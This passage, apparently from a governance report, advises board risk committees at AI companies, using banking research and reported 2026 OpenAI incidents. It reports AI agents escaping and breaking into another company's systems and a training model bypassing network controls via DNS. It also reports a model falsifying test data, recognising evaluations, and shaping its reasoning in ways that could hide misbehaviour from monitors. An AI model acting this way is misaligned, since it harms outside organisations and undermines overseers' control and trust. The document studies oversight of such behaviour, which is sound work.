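The plan is weaker on who is responsible for what. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents, which helps explain why several teams saw parts of the problem but nobody dealt with all of it. It promises to set out which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who can pause an activity, warn outsiders or approve a restart. These are the right gaps to fill, but in August OpenAI named no one for any of these decisions and gave no date for settling them.

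The plan is especially loose about warning outsiders, since it mentions notifying affected parties "where appropriate" and sets no deadline. OpenAI published it on 26 August, at least two weeks after its security team learned of the Medicare incident, and the email to Australia went out 15 days after publication. The plan also has no rule for telling the Safety and Security Committee about an incident. At Credit Suisse, too, the executives' committee could decide for itself not to escalate a problem further.

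A director who had followed the six steps might therefore send management something like this:

> When staff have credible evidence that an agent has entered another organisation's systems, the head of security warns that organisation by telephone and in writing within 72 hours, even if the investigation is unfinished. She tells the committee's chair within 24 hours. Tests that contributed to the incident restart only after she signs a statement of what went wrong and what has changed. The rule takes effect on 31 January. In April the committee will trace the two most recent cases through it.

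Management might object that early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and that a chair who hears about every suspicion will soon stop paying attention. The director could answer the first point by accepting warnings that are clearly marked as uncertain. The second is a fair reason to set a threshold, but the threshold should depend on what the agent did as well as how much data it took. The Medicare incident might never have reached the committee under a test based only on the amount of data.

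## Challenging a decision and following it up

A director can spend a month diagnosing a process, but a release has a launch date that becomes harder to move each week. A committee's influence on a release therefore depends heavily on how early it learns of the plan.

### When the committee should first see a release

Suppose a company wants to launch a model on 1 June. In February, a month's delay would cost it little. By the middle of May it has promised large customers early access, booked computing capacity and briefed journalists. The same delay would now break contracts, and a director who asks for it will need much stronger evidence. The committee should therefore ask its main questions before the company makes those promises.

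| Time | What the committee receives | What it can still change cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks before launch | A first paper on the model's expected abilities, the planned tests and the outside evaluators | The tests |
| 8 weeks before | Early results, including the bad ones | The date, the safeguards and who gets access |
| 2 weeks before | The final paper, on the version that will ship | Conditions on the release |
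| 30 days after | Results from real use, next to what staff predicted | Access and monitoring |
| 90 days after | An independent check of every condition | Whether restrictions end |

Sixteen weeks would be far too long for a minor update, and a company can shorten the gaps. The order matters more, because nobody should announce a date until the committee has seen the early results. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, complained after leaving that the company rushes from one launch to the next without leaving enough room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

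The timing of GPT-6 Astra's release suggests that a late review could have changed little. When OpenAI paused parts of its work on the model in August, it made clear that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it launched the model two days later. The directors may have seen the evidence weeks before the public did, but if they received both conclusions together at the end of August, they could decide little besides the release date.

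### What the committee's paper should contain

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013) examines the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Management presented a single option on 99% of the issues. Directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5%, and asked for more information or a later update on 8%.

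The directors were less passive than those figures suggest. In 63% of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative of their own, or declined to vote with the chief executive. Minutes also omit plans that a chief executive drops because he expects opposition. But a committee shown only one option must accept it or stop everything, and most people will accept a plan that looks roughly sensible.

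A release paper of about ten pages could contain:

- The proposed release and at least two real alternatives, such as releasing to vetted customers first or withholding the model's ability to use certain tools.
- The exact version that staff tested, and every change since.
- The worst results, on the first page, with the names of staff who disagree with the recommendation.
- What nobody tested, and why.
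- The outside evaluators' findings in their own words, with the number of days they had.
- What the company has already promised to customers and investors.
- Who can withdraw the model after launch, and what would make them do it.

The order of points in a document affects what busy readers notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a public summary of the Astra launch, lists the fall in the model's monitorability fifth of seven points. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can spot misbehaviour from a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A committee would want the fall reported on page one, because monitoring is one of the safeguards the release depends on.

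Directors also need to see the caveats before they vote. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the detailed safety report it publishes with a model. The revision expanded on the limits of the tests and stressed that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The directors should know whether the board paper they had on 3 September contained that warning.

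A ten-page limit forces management to leave things out, which gives it some control over what directors consider. The committee's own staff can read the full results and tell members what is missing. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, described its concerns as "the entire swath of safety and security issues" in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. With a remit that wide, the committee should not let the people who want to launch decide entirely on their own what goes on page one.

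### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the paper reports that testers gave the model 300 chances to attack a computer system outside its task, and it never did. The model could still fail many times despite that result.

If the model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a test with no failures rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A director can estimate this limit in her head by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

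| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number could be far lower, even zero. The test can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 1,000 times a day, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate would still complete 300 trials without a failure about three times in four.

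In one of Astra's tests, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification.

A committee that receives the 300 clean trials should ask management several further questions.

- How bad is one failure? Ten thousand clumsy emails a day might be tolerable. Ten thousand intrusions would not be, and even one a day might be too many.
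- Are these 300 different situations? If testers ran 30 situations ten times each, and the model tends to behave the same way every time it meets a given situation, the evidence is closer to 30 trials. The plausible failure rate then rises to about 10%.
- Who decided that a trial was clean? If an automated grader notices only half of all failures, the plausible rate doubles to 2%.
- Do the trials resemble real use? The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Customers will often write instructions of the first kind.
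- Did the model recognise the test? Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo had three days, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way.
- What catches the failures that remain? A monitor that stops 99% of 10,000 failures still lets 100 through. Astra's monitor also cannot automatically pause the model in every product, and one of OpenAI's interfaces does without it.

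Some answers may suggest less risk and others more. The institute's exercises were deliberately hard, so ordinary customers should see fewer attacks than its testers did. The institute also could not tell to what extent Astra attacked because it had worked out that the targets were simulated. A model that behaves badly only when it knows its surroundings are simulated would be less dangerous than the raw numbers suggest, but the institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly called their surroundings simulated before doing real damage.

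More trials help only if they test the right behaviour. OpenAI planted tempting targets beside its hardest hacking tasks, and Astra attacked none of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55% of runs at its highest setting. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. It also used Astra to replay 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given earlier models, and its monitor flagged 34 responses as serious misbehaviour, or about 630 per million tasks. This rate is a better guide to daily use than the planted targets, but OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers, and the figure depends on what the monitor detected.

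Management will often answer that the new model is safer than the old one, and Astra received about half as many serious flags as its predecessor on this replay. The argument is fair if customers would otherwise keep using the older model, but weaker if the new model can do much more, because each failure may cause more harm. The committee should ask for the expected harm under each option, even if staff can only estimate it roughly.

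### Getting doubts into the open

Directors often keep good questions to themselves because they misread their colleagues. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards*, surveyed outside directors of medium-sized US companies and found that they tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries about the company's strategy. This made them less likely to speak up, and companies that were doing badly were then more likely to persist with the same strategy.

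If two members of a four-person committee doubt a release but each thinks they are alone, both may vote for it. The minutes would then show a unanimous vote, and nobody would learn that half the committee had doubts.

The chair can prevent this with little effort. Two days before the meeting, each member sends the committee's secretary a short note with her main worry and whether she would release the model today. The secretary circulates all the notes at once, so nobody can adjust hers after reading the others. At the meeting, the chair speaks last. Westphal and Bednar also found that outside directors misread one another's views less when they were friends, which is a reason for members to spend time together without executives present.

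Some boards try to guarantee an argument by appointing a devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue it. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. They did better even than groups whose advocate was known to believe the assigned view. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held.

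These were short laboratory discussions among people with little at stake, so they are only a rough guide to a committee that will meet for years. If nobody on the committee has doubts, an assigned critic is probably still better than none. But the chair can often find a sincere critic, such as the engineer who argued against the release or the evaluator who was least satisfied, and give that person twenty minutes before management presents its case.

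### Approve, attach conditions, delay or refuse

The committee should end its discussion with one of four decisions. "Management noted the committee's concerns" is not one of them, because it leaves management free to go ahead without answering those concerns.

The committee should record which evidence its members relied on for each approval. If a later test contradicts that evidence, the committee will know which approvals to reopen.

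Approval with conditions is the most tempting outcome because both doubters and enthusiasts can accept it. It suits problems that the company can safely address after launch, for example by reporting on false alarms each month. If a problem could cause harm on the first day, a promise to fix it within 30 days is not enough protection, and the committee should delay the release.

A condition also has to be specific enough to fail. In the Astra system card, OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not put a figure on the limit there. Yet it has a test that could supply one. Staff tell a model how to write its reasoning, for example only in lower-case letters, and measure how often it manages. A model that can shape its reasoning on request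 may also be able to hide things in it. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), Astra managed 60.9% of the time and its predecessor 16.1%. A committee could turn the promise into a rule:

> No model that scores higher than Astra on this test enters internal use until an outside evaluator has confirmed another way to detect hidden misbehaviour. The head of safety reports each new model's score to the committee within a week.

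The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn called on its committee to suspend the development of models that would be harder to monitor, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. A committee can treat such a request like a release paper, by voting on it and recording the reasons.

When the committee imposes a delay, it should state what evidence would end it and who will judge that evidence, or management will treat the delay as a matter of waiting. A refusal applies to the model in its present form, and should state what must change before management brings it back. Otherwise executives can return every fortnight with a small change until the members tire.

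Any member who disagrees should be able to attach a page to the minutes in her own words, which management may answer but not edit. The page should give her reason, the evidence that would change her mind and the outcome she expects. Company lawyers often prefer brief minutes because opponents in a lawsuit can obtain them, and a detailed objection may embarrass the company later. But silent minutes can also harm directors in court, as Blue Bell's directors found. At the 90-day review, the committee can compare the dissenter's prediction with what happened. If she was wrong, she and her colleagues learn something about how much weight to give her next warning.

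### Following up at Commonwealth Bank

A board committee at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia received warnings and very little happened in response, whereas Credit Suisse's directors could say that the warnings about Archegos never reached them.

In August 2017 Australia's financial crime agency sued the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, mainly over large cash deposits made through its deposit machines. The bank had reported more than 53,000 of them late, and it eventually agreed to pay A$700 million. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, set up a panel to examine how this and other failures happened. The panel's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018) is unusually frank about the board.

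Internal auditors had given the bank's controls against money laundering a failing "red" rating in 2013, 2015 and 2016. The board's audit committee received these reports but did not press the responsible executives hard enough to close the gaps. The panel also found that the board and its committees lacked urgency in holding management to account for risks that did not show up in the accounts. Excellent profits "dulled the senses" of the institution, and a friendly, collaborative culture discouraged criticism.

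Three red reports are easier to pick out in hindsight than they were among everything else the directors had to read, but a simple rule would have helped. When a serious finding comes back a second time, the executive responsible appears before the committee in person with a date for fixing it. If it comes back a third time, the committee asks the board to cut that executive's bonus. An AI company could apply the rule to a test environment that keeps failing its isolation checks.

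The regulator's follow-up was much firmer than the bank's had been. It made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital and had an outside firm, Promontory, check each promised fix. The regulator removed half of the capital requirement in 2020 and the rest in 2022. The bank therefore had a financial reason to complete the fixes and could not decide for itself when they were complete.

### Who checks that management met the conditions

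A release committee can copy both features. When it sets a condition, it should name an internal auditor, an outside evaluator or its own staff to certify the repair, and never the team that carries it out. It should also decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes. For example, access to the model could automatically be limited to the customers who had it in the first week. Management would then have to ask for more time, and the committee would not need the courage to impose a penalty after a missed deadline.

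The type of check matters too. OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying records of the July attack on Hugging Face. In the replay, the system alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test was worth running, but the engineers who built the system had already studied the attack, so a failure would have been alarming.

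A real incident in September was a fairer test. During training, a model exploited a fault in the system that translates internet addresses (DNS) and got limited access to the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The monitoring caught a problem nobody had prepared it for, but only after the model was online.

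An auditor can produce similar evidence without waiting for an accident. OpenAI says its Control Room system can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor could give such an order at three in the morning, without warning the team, and measure how long the output takes to stop.

The outside evaluators now working at OpenAI could also check whether the committee's conditions are met, since their projects cover some of the relevant subjects. According to ITPro, METR will study alignment and monitoring on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Apollo will test whether OpenAI's systems would detect reasoning aimed at subverting the company's controls, according to thezvi. The committee could require evaluators, in future agreements, to check specific conditions it has set and report to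 it directly.

### Who made OpenAI's decisions in 2026

In the two months from August 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, cleared one model and held back another. Risk committees exist to influence decisions like these, but the public accounts identify who made the decision in only one of the four cases.

| Decision | What OpenAI did | Who is known to have decided | What is known of the committee's part |
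|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, and held its largest run until 28 August | Nobody named | Nothing |
| Clearance of GPT-6 Astra | Launched it on 3 September | Management | Nothing |
| September pause | Stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | Nobody named | Nothing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back its release, announced on 28 September | Nobody named, though the head of safety systems explained it | Nothing |

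OpenAI describes the August pause only with the words "we paused". Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not resume their training runs until the runs met new safety requirements, however long that took. A delay should work this way, with the restart tied to requirements rather than a date. But the published accounts do not mention anyone outside management checking that the company had met the requirements.

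That gap soon mattered. OpenAI had used the pause partly to strengthen isolation and network controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later a model in training bypassed the network controls through the DNS fault. Even if that model belonged to a different run, the committee should ask who tested the new isolation before work resumed and whether the test covered DNS.

OpenAI then paused again. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition is looser than Glaese's, because almost any new safeguard is "additional" and OpenAI judges its own confidence. OpenAI later disclosed that the pause had lasted 11 days.

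The clearance of Astra is better documented. According to the system card, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and it was "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. Management therefore made the decision, as the Preparedness Framework provides. The committee may have reviewed or even approved it, but the card's account of the decision doesn't mention the committee.

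OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of the four because no accident forced it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. CBS News reports her saying that a model that respects limits more may also give up too easily, and that this one gave up less readily than its predecessors. Associated Press attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, so staff could evidently stop a commercially attractive release, or at least persuade whoever made the decision. A committee would still want to know what score the bar required and how far the model fell short, so that management cannot quietly lower the bar for the next version.

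The committee may go unmentioned for at least two reasons. Its members may have insisted on some of these decisions and let executives announce them, which would be normal in many companies. Or management may have acted alone and told the committee afterwards. It is good when management stops without being forced to, but that doesn't show whether the committee could have forced it.

Confidentiality does not fully explain the silence, because one sentence about Astra would have revealed no secrets. OpenAI made a similar disclosure in September 2024, when it said that the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for its o1-preview model before launch, as Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported.

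On 18 November, OpenAI described its process again in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These reviews would give a committee natural points at which to step in well before a launch. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This wording lets management choose which determinations the directors see. Replacing "may" with "must" for the most capable models would remove that choice.

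Outsiders may eventually learn more through a lawsuit. California alleges in a suit filed on 16 November that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has tested these claims yet, and OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that led it to strengthen its controls. If the case reaches discovery, the state's lawyers will probably ask for the committee's minutes, which should show what its members knew before each restart and whether any of them objected.

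## Judging whether a committee works

A lawsuit might reveal how one committee behaved on a few occasions, but not whether risk committees make companies safer. There are too few AI companies, and their committees are too new, to settle that. Banks offer better evidence, because dozens of them have had board risk committees since the 1990s and investors can see their losses.

### Banks with stronger risk controls

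In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of US banking system assets in 2007. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2013.

The study scored each company's risk controls every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six parts of the score measured the standing of the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two parts measured whether any independent director on the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than the average committee.

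They measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average company's tail risk was 4.7%. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies) had tail risk that was 5.4% to 13.2% lower the next year, depending on the method. Its shares therefore fell by an average of about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%.

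The differences were wider during the financial crisis. Companies with stronger controls in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, better stock returns and about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. The same increase in the score was associated with an 89% higher return on assets, but Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of these crisis estimates.

Only part of this is evidence for board committees. When Ellul and Yerramilli examined the committee and the chief risk officer separately, better board oversight seemed to explain most of the lower tail risk and the smaller share of bad loans during the crisis. Over the whole period, only the officer's standing was clearly linked to lower tail risk, and that link disappeared when they compared each company with its own past. The evidence for the committee alone therefore comes mainly from the two crisis years.

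Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) also studied banks in the crisis. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) summarises their findings: banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better stock returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. This gives some support to the direct reporting line recommended above. But stock returns measure what shareholders gained, and the banks with that reporting line may have been better run in other ways.

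### Careful companies may choose strong committees

A cautious bank may both lend carefully and hire a powerful risk officer, so it would look safer than its rivals even if the officer achieved nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this when they studied the 1998 Russian financial crisis. The banks with the highest tail risk that year did not strengthen their controls more than others afterwards, and their controls were still weaker over the following decade. A bank's attitude to risk seems to last and to shape both its lending and its controls.

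Comparing each company with its own past removes the effect of any attitude to risk that stays the same, but it can't rule out a new chief executive who cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore tried to predict each company's controls from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, which the company itself did not choose. Stronger predicted controls also went with lower tail risk. This method works only if companies of similar size had nothing else in common that later affected their risk, which nobody can fully check. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole result, but concede that the effect of attitudes is very hard to separate from the effect of controls.

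### Banks that had to add a committee

A law that forces companies to have a committee avoids much of this difficulty. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, comparing those that a new law required to add a risk committee with those that already had one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shares in both groups typically moved 3% a day before the law and 2% after it. Something other than the new committees must then have caused the drop.

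Risk fell after the law, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no sign that the new committees had caused it. They found weak evidence that new chief risk officers increased risk. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which did not need a committee, and again found no effect. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reaches the same conclusion.

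Several things could have hidden a real benefit. The sample is small, and the years before the law include the financial crisis, when large swings in share prices would have made a modest effect hard to detect. Comparisons near a threshold also provide little evidence about the largest banks. Above all, this study measured whether a bank had a committee, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength of banks' risk controls. Both findings could be right if a strong risk function helps but a committee that exists mainly to satisfy a rule does not.

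Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have treated the rules as a nuisance, or appointed people who could not spot serious problems. Banks did write more about risk, using the word 170 times in the average annual report in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. A committee might even lead executives to take more risks. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited in the same paper, found that banks that hired a chief risk officer went on to use more derivatives. They attribute this to "moral licensing", the tendency to take more liberties after doing something responsible.

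Another explanation is that the committees were never likely to reduce risk. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, argue that shareholders want a bank to take the right amount of risk, which may be more than it takes now. A committee that gives directors better information can help them reach that amount from either direction. Many large, complex banks had set one up before the law required it, and a bank that had not may have had little to gain. In data from 2003 to 2018, Stulz and colleagues found no evidence that committees lowered risk or improved performance. (Stulz consults for financial institutions, and one of his co-authors chairs a bank's board.)

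If this theory is right, a committee that serves shareholders well may do little to protect the public. The Dodd-Frank results also give reason for caution about the White House Accord, because a company that sets up a committee by January because it promised to is more like the banks compelled by law than those that chose strong controls voluntarily.

### Eighteen meetings at Silicon Valley Bank

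Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met unusually often in the year before the bank collapsed in March 2023. The bank's proxy statement, the document a listed company sends shareholders before its annual meeting, lists 18 committee meetings in 2022, up from seven in 2021. The average in Ellul and Yerramilli's data was just over five.

The bank had taken deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced that it had sold some of the bonds at a loss, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

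The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review that April and blamed its own staff as well as the bank's leaders. It concluded that management had not given the board adequate information and that the board had not held management to account. For about eight months of 2022 the bank had no chief risk officer. When the bank's model showed too much exposure to interest rates, executives changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds the bank held. Executives' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price, with no measure of risk. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

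The committee may have met more often because of trouble, so the extra meetings don't show that meeting often does harm. But a ranking by number of meetings would have put this committee near the top. Reading the 18 sets of minutes and checking what management did differently after each meeting would have been more useful. When a model fails a safety test at an AI company, staff can fix the model or make the test easier, which is the equivalent of changing the assumption. Anyone assessing a committee there should look for cases where staff fixed the model and cases where they eased the test.

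### Signs of an effective committee

Five signs are a better guide to whether a committee works than the number of meetings it holds. People inside the company can check all five if the committee keeps proper records, but outsiders usually see only limited evidence of them.

| Sign | What an insider can check | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | Management's first proposal against what the company did | Whether safety reports credit the committee with a change |
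| Conditions imposed and met | Deadlines, who certified each repair, and what followed a missed date | Whether the company publishes conditions and later results |
| Time from incident to committee | The days between the first staff sighting and the chair hearing of it | The days between the incident and the public hearing of it |
| Turnover of members who dissent | Votes and written objections next to departures | Resignations and the reasons the company gives |
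| Access to staff | Requests that management refused or delayed | Rights in the charter, and what outside evaluators report |

Changed decisions are hard to count because executives may drop a plan they expect the committee to oppose, or add a weak proposal for it to remove. An insider can deal with both problems by asking each executive and each committee member separately which decision the committee last changed and what the company lost as a result. If the members describe a three-week delay that the executives can't remember, the committee had less influence than its members believe.

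If management meets every condition a committee sets, that should also raise questions, because the committee may have asked only for things management already planned to do. Suppose one committee set 12 conditions last year and management met them all on time. Another set 12, management missed four deadlines, and the company restricted access to the model until management had caught up. The second committee has shown that the company acts when management misses a condition.

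The slowest incident to reach the committee's chair matters more than the typical one. If nine incidents reached the chair in a day and the tenth took 60 days, the median is one day and the average about seven. Either figure would look acceptable in an annual report, though the tenth incident may have been the most important. The measurement should also start when an employee first sees the problem. If it starts when someone formally declares an incident, staff can improve the figure by declaring later.

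One departure from a committee of four proves little, since directors leave for many reasons. But a member who leaves within months of opposing a launch deserves attention, and other directors can ask her in private why she left. US securities rules help outsiders a little by requiring a listed company to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, if its executives know of the disagreement.

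That rule reveals a disagreement only if the director voices it. Donald Harrison left SpaceX's board on 4 November 2026 after more than a decade. Business Standard's *SpaceX director Donald Harrison resigns from board a day after US election* reports that SpaceX said in its filing that he did not leave because of a disagreement with the company. That may well be true. But a director who did disagree, and wanted to keep his friends and future board seats, would have good reason not to say so.

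Access is the easiest sign of a working committee to test from inside the company. An auditor can list every document the committee asked for, with the date it arrived, and every employee below senior management whom members met without a manager present. Stulz and colleagues interviewed 14 chairs of bank risk committees, who thought it important to have direct contact and a good working relationship with the leaders of the risk team. The chairs reported little tension with chief executives over this, though they might not admit to it. A chief executive who treats such contact as disloyal would be unusual by the chairs' account.

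The chairs of the banks' committees also told Stulz and colleagues that regulatory matters took up much of their time, and many dealt with supervisors themselves. A bank supervisor can read a committee's papers and compare them with those of other banks. No regulator has such routine access to the committees of AI companies. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires so little disclosure.

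### Vetoes that nobody sees

Companies have sound reasons to keep a committee's work private. Members and the engineers they question will speak more freely if they don't expect their doubts to be published. Attackers might learn what a model can do from a public account of why the committee stopped it. Executives who fear public embarrassment may also bring plans to the committee later, or in a more finished state.

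Outsiders can't tell a silent committee that works from a silent one that does nothing. Suppose an effective committee changes one release in five and a captive one changes none. An outsider who doesn't know which kind a company has gives each a 50% chance. The company then makes ten releases, and she hears of no changes.

| How often the public learns of a change | Chance that an effective committee would show none in ten releases | Her new estimate that the committee is effective |
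|---|---|---|
| Always | 11% | 10% |
| One time in ten | 82% | 45% |
| Never | 100% | 50% |

If the company always disclosed the changes its risk committee made to releases, ten releases without a disclosed change would be strong evidence against the committee. If it never discloses them, an outside observer learns nothing from those ten releases and has no more reason to trust the committee than on the day the board created it. An effective committee loses the most from this lack of disclosure, because a single confirmed change would distinguish it from one that management controls.

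Confidentiality is much easier to justify for members' individual opinions than for the committee's results. Without disclosing individual votes, a company could publish each year how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it changed or delayed, how many conditions management met on time, and the longest the committee took to learn of an incident. An external auditor could check the figures against the minutes.

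The company has to commit in advance to publishing these figures. If it can choose when to publish, it will describe a veto that makes it look responsible and say nothing in the years without one. A company that makes three major releases a year would find it hard to hide which one the committee delayed, so it might wait a year before publishing. Members might also demand a small change each year to avoid reporting a zero. The auditor can reduce this risk by describing in general terms how much each change mattered.

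Publicity may still make some members more timid. The Chinese listed companies described earlier publish directors' votes, and their directors rarely dissent, but nobody knows how often they would have dissented in private. That risk is a reason to publish the committee's results but not individual votes, at least at first.

### SpaceX

Outsiders will soon have six committees to compare, one at each company that signed the Accord. SpaceX's may be the hardest to judge. The company bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, and is now publicly listed and controlled by its founder, Elon Musk.

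SpaceX told investors before its listing that it would be a controlled company (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*). Only its audit committee must therefore be fully independent. In June 2026, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected in a letter to SpaceX that the shares with extra votes have no expiry date. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, lose their special votes once too few of them remain.

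Business Standard lists the directors whom SpaceX considers independent. Five remain after Harrison's departure: Ira Ehrenpreis, Roelof Botha, Luke Nosek, Steve Jurvetson and Randy Glein. Several have long-standing ties to Musk's companies. Ehrenpreis also sits on Tesla's board, and Glein was an observer on SpaceX's board for more than 16 years before joining it in February 2026, according to Business Reporter. SpaceX reviewed Ehrenpreis's Tesla ties and decided that he met Nasdaq's independence standard.

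That standard is loose enough that SpaceX counted Harrison as independent while he worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet is SpaceX's second-largest shareholder and sells rival AI models.

These directors are also busy. Botha and Glein guide SpaceX's side of the talks on a possible merger with Tesla, according to Business Standard's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*. In May, Business Reporter expected Glein to chair the audit committee as well. If SpaceX gave that committee oversight of AI, Glein could be overseeing the company's accounts and Grok's safety while helping to guide merger talks between two of Musk's companies.

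Musk has a financial incentive to move fast. Dastin and colleagues report that parts of his pay depend on SpaceX reaching a market value of up to $7.5 trillion, and on data centres in space that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The board that set those targets would have to appoint the people who might slow him down.

SpaceX's habits would also test a committee. In its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, the company describes a five-step method that begins by questioning requirements and deleting unnecessary processes, and writes that its philosophy "embraces failure as an essential learning opportunity". This has worked well for rockets, where engineers can clear the area before a test flight and study the wreckage. It suits AI models less well, because a failure may happen on someone else's computers and staff may not notice it for weeks. Engineers trained in this method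 will want to delete the conditions a committee sets, so the charter would have to prevent them from doing so.

### Google, Meta and Nvidia

A controlled company can choose to go further than the rules require. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has most of the votes, but Dastin and colleagues note that most of its directors are independent. Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission also required a privacy committee of independent directors whom Zuckerberg could not remove on his own. A similar clause would strengthen an AI committee at Meta more than another test of independence would. But it took a regulator to obtain the first clause, and the Accord lacks that power.

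In 2025, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its record on competition law. The company could extend that committee's work to dangerous models. But overseeing compliance with competition law takes mostly legal skills, so Alphabet would probably have to add a member who understands model testing.

Nvidia has no controlling shareholder, which makes it easier for its directors to act independently. In 2025 its board had three standing committees, for audit, pay and nominations. Most of its income comes from selling chips to other AI developers, so its directors could be strict about Nvidia's own models without losing much income. They would find it much harder to support a general slowdown that reduced its customers' orders.

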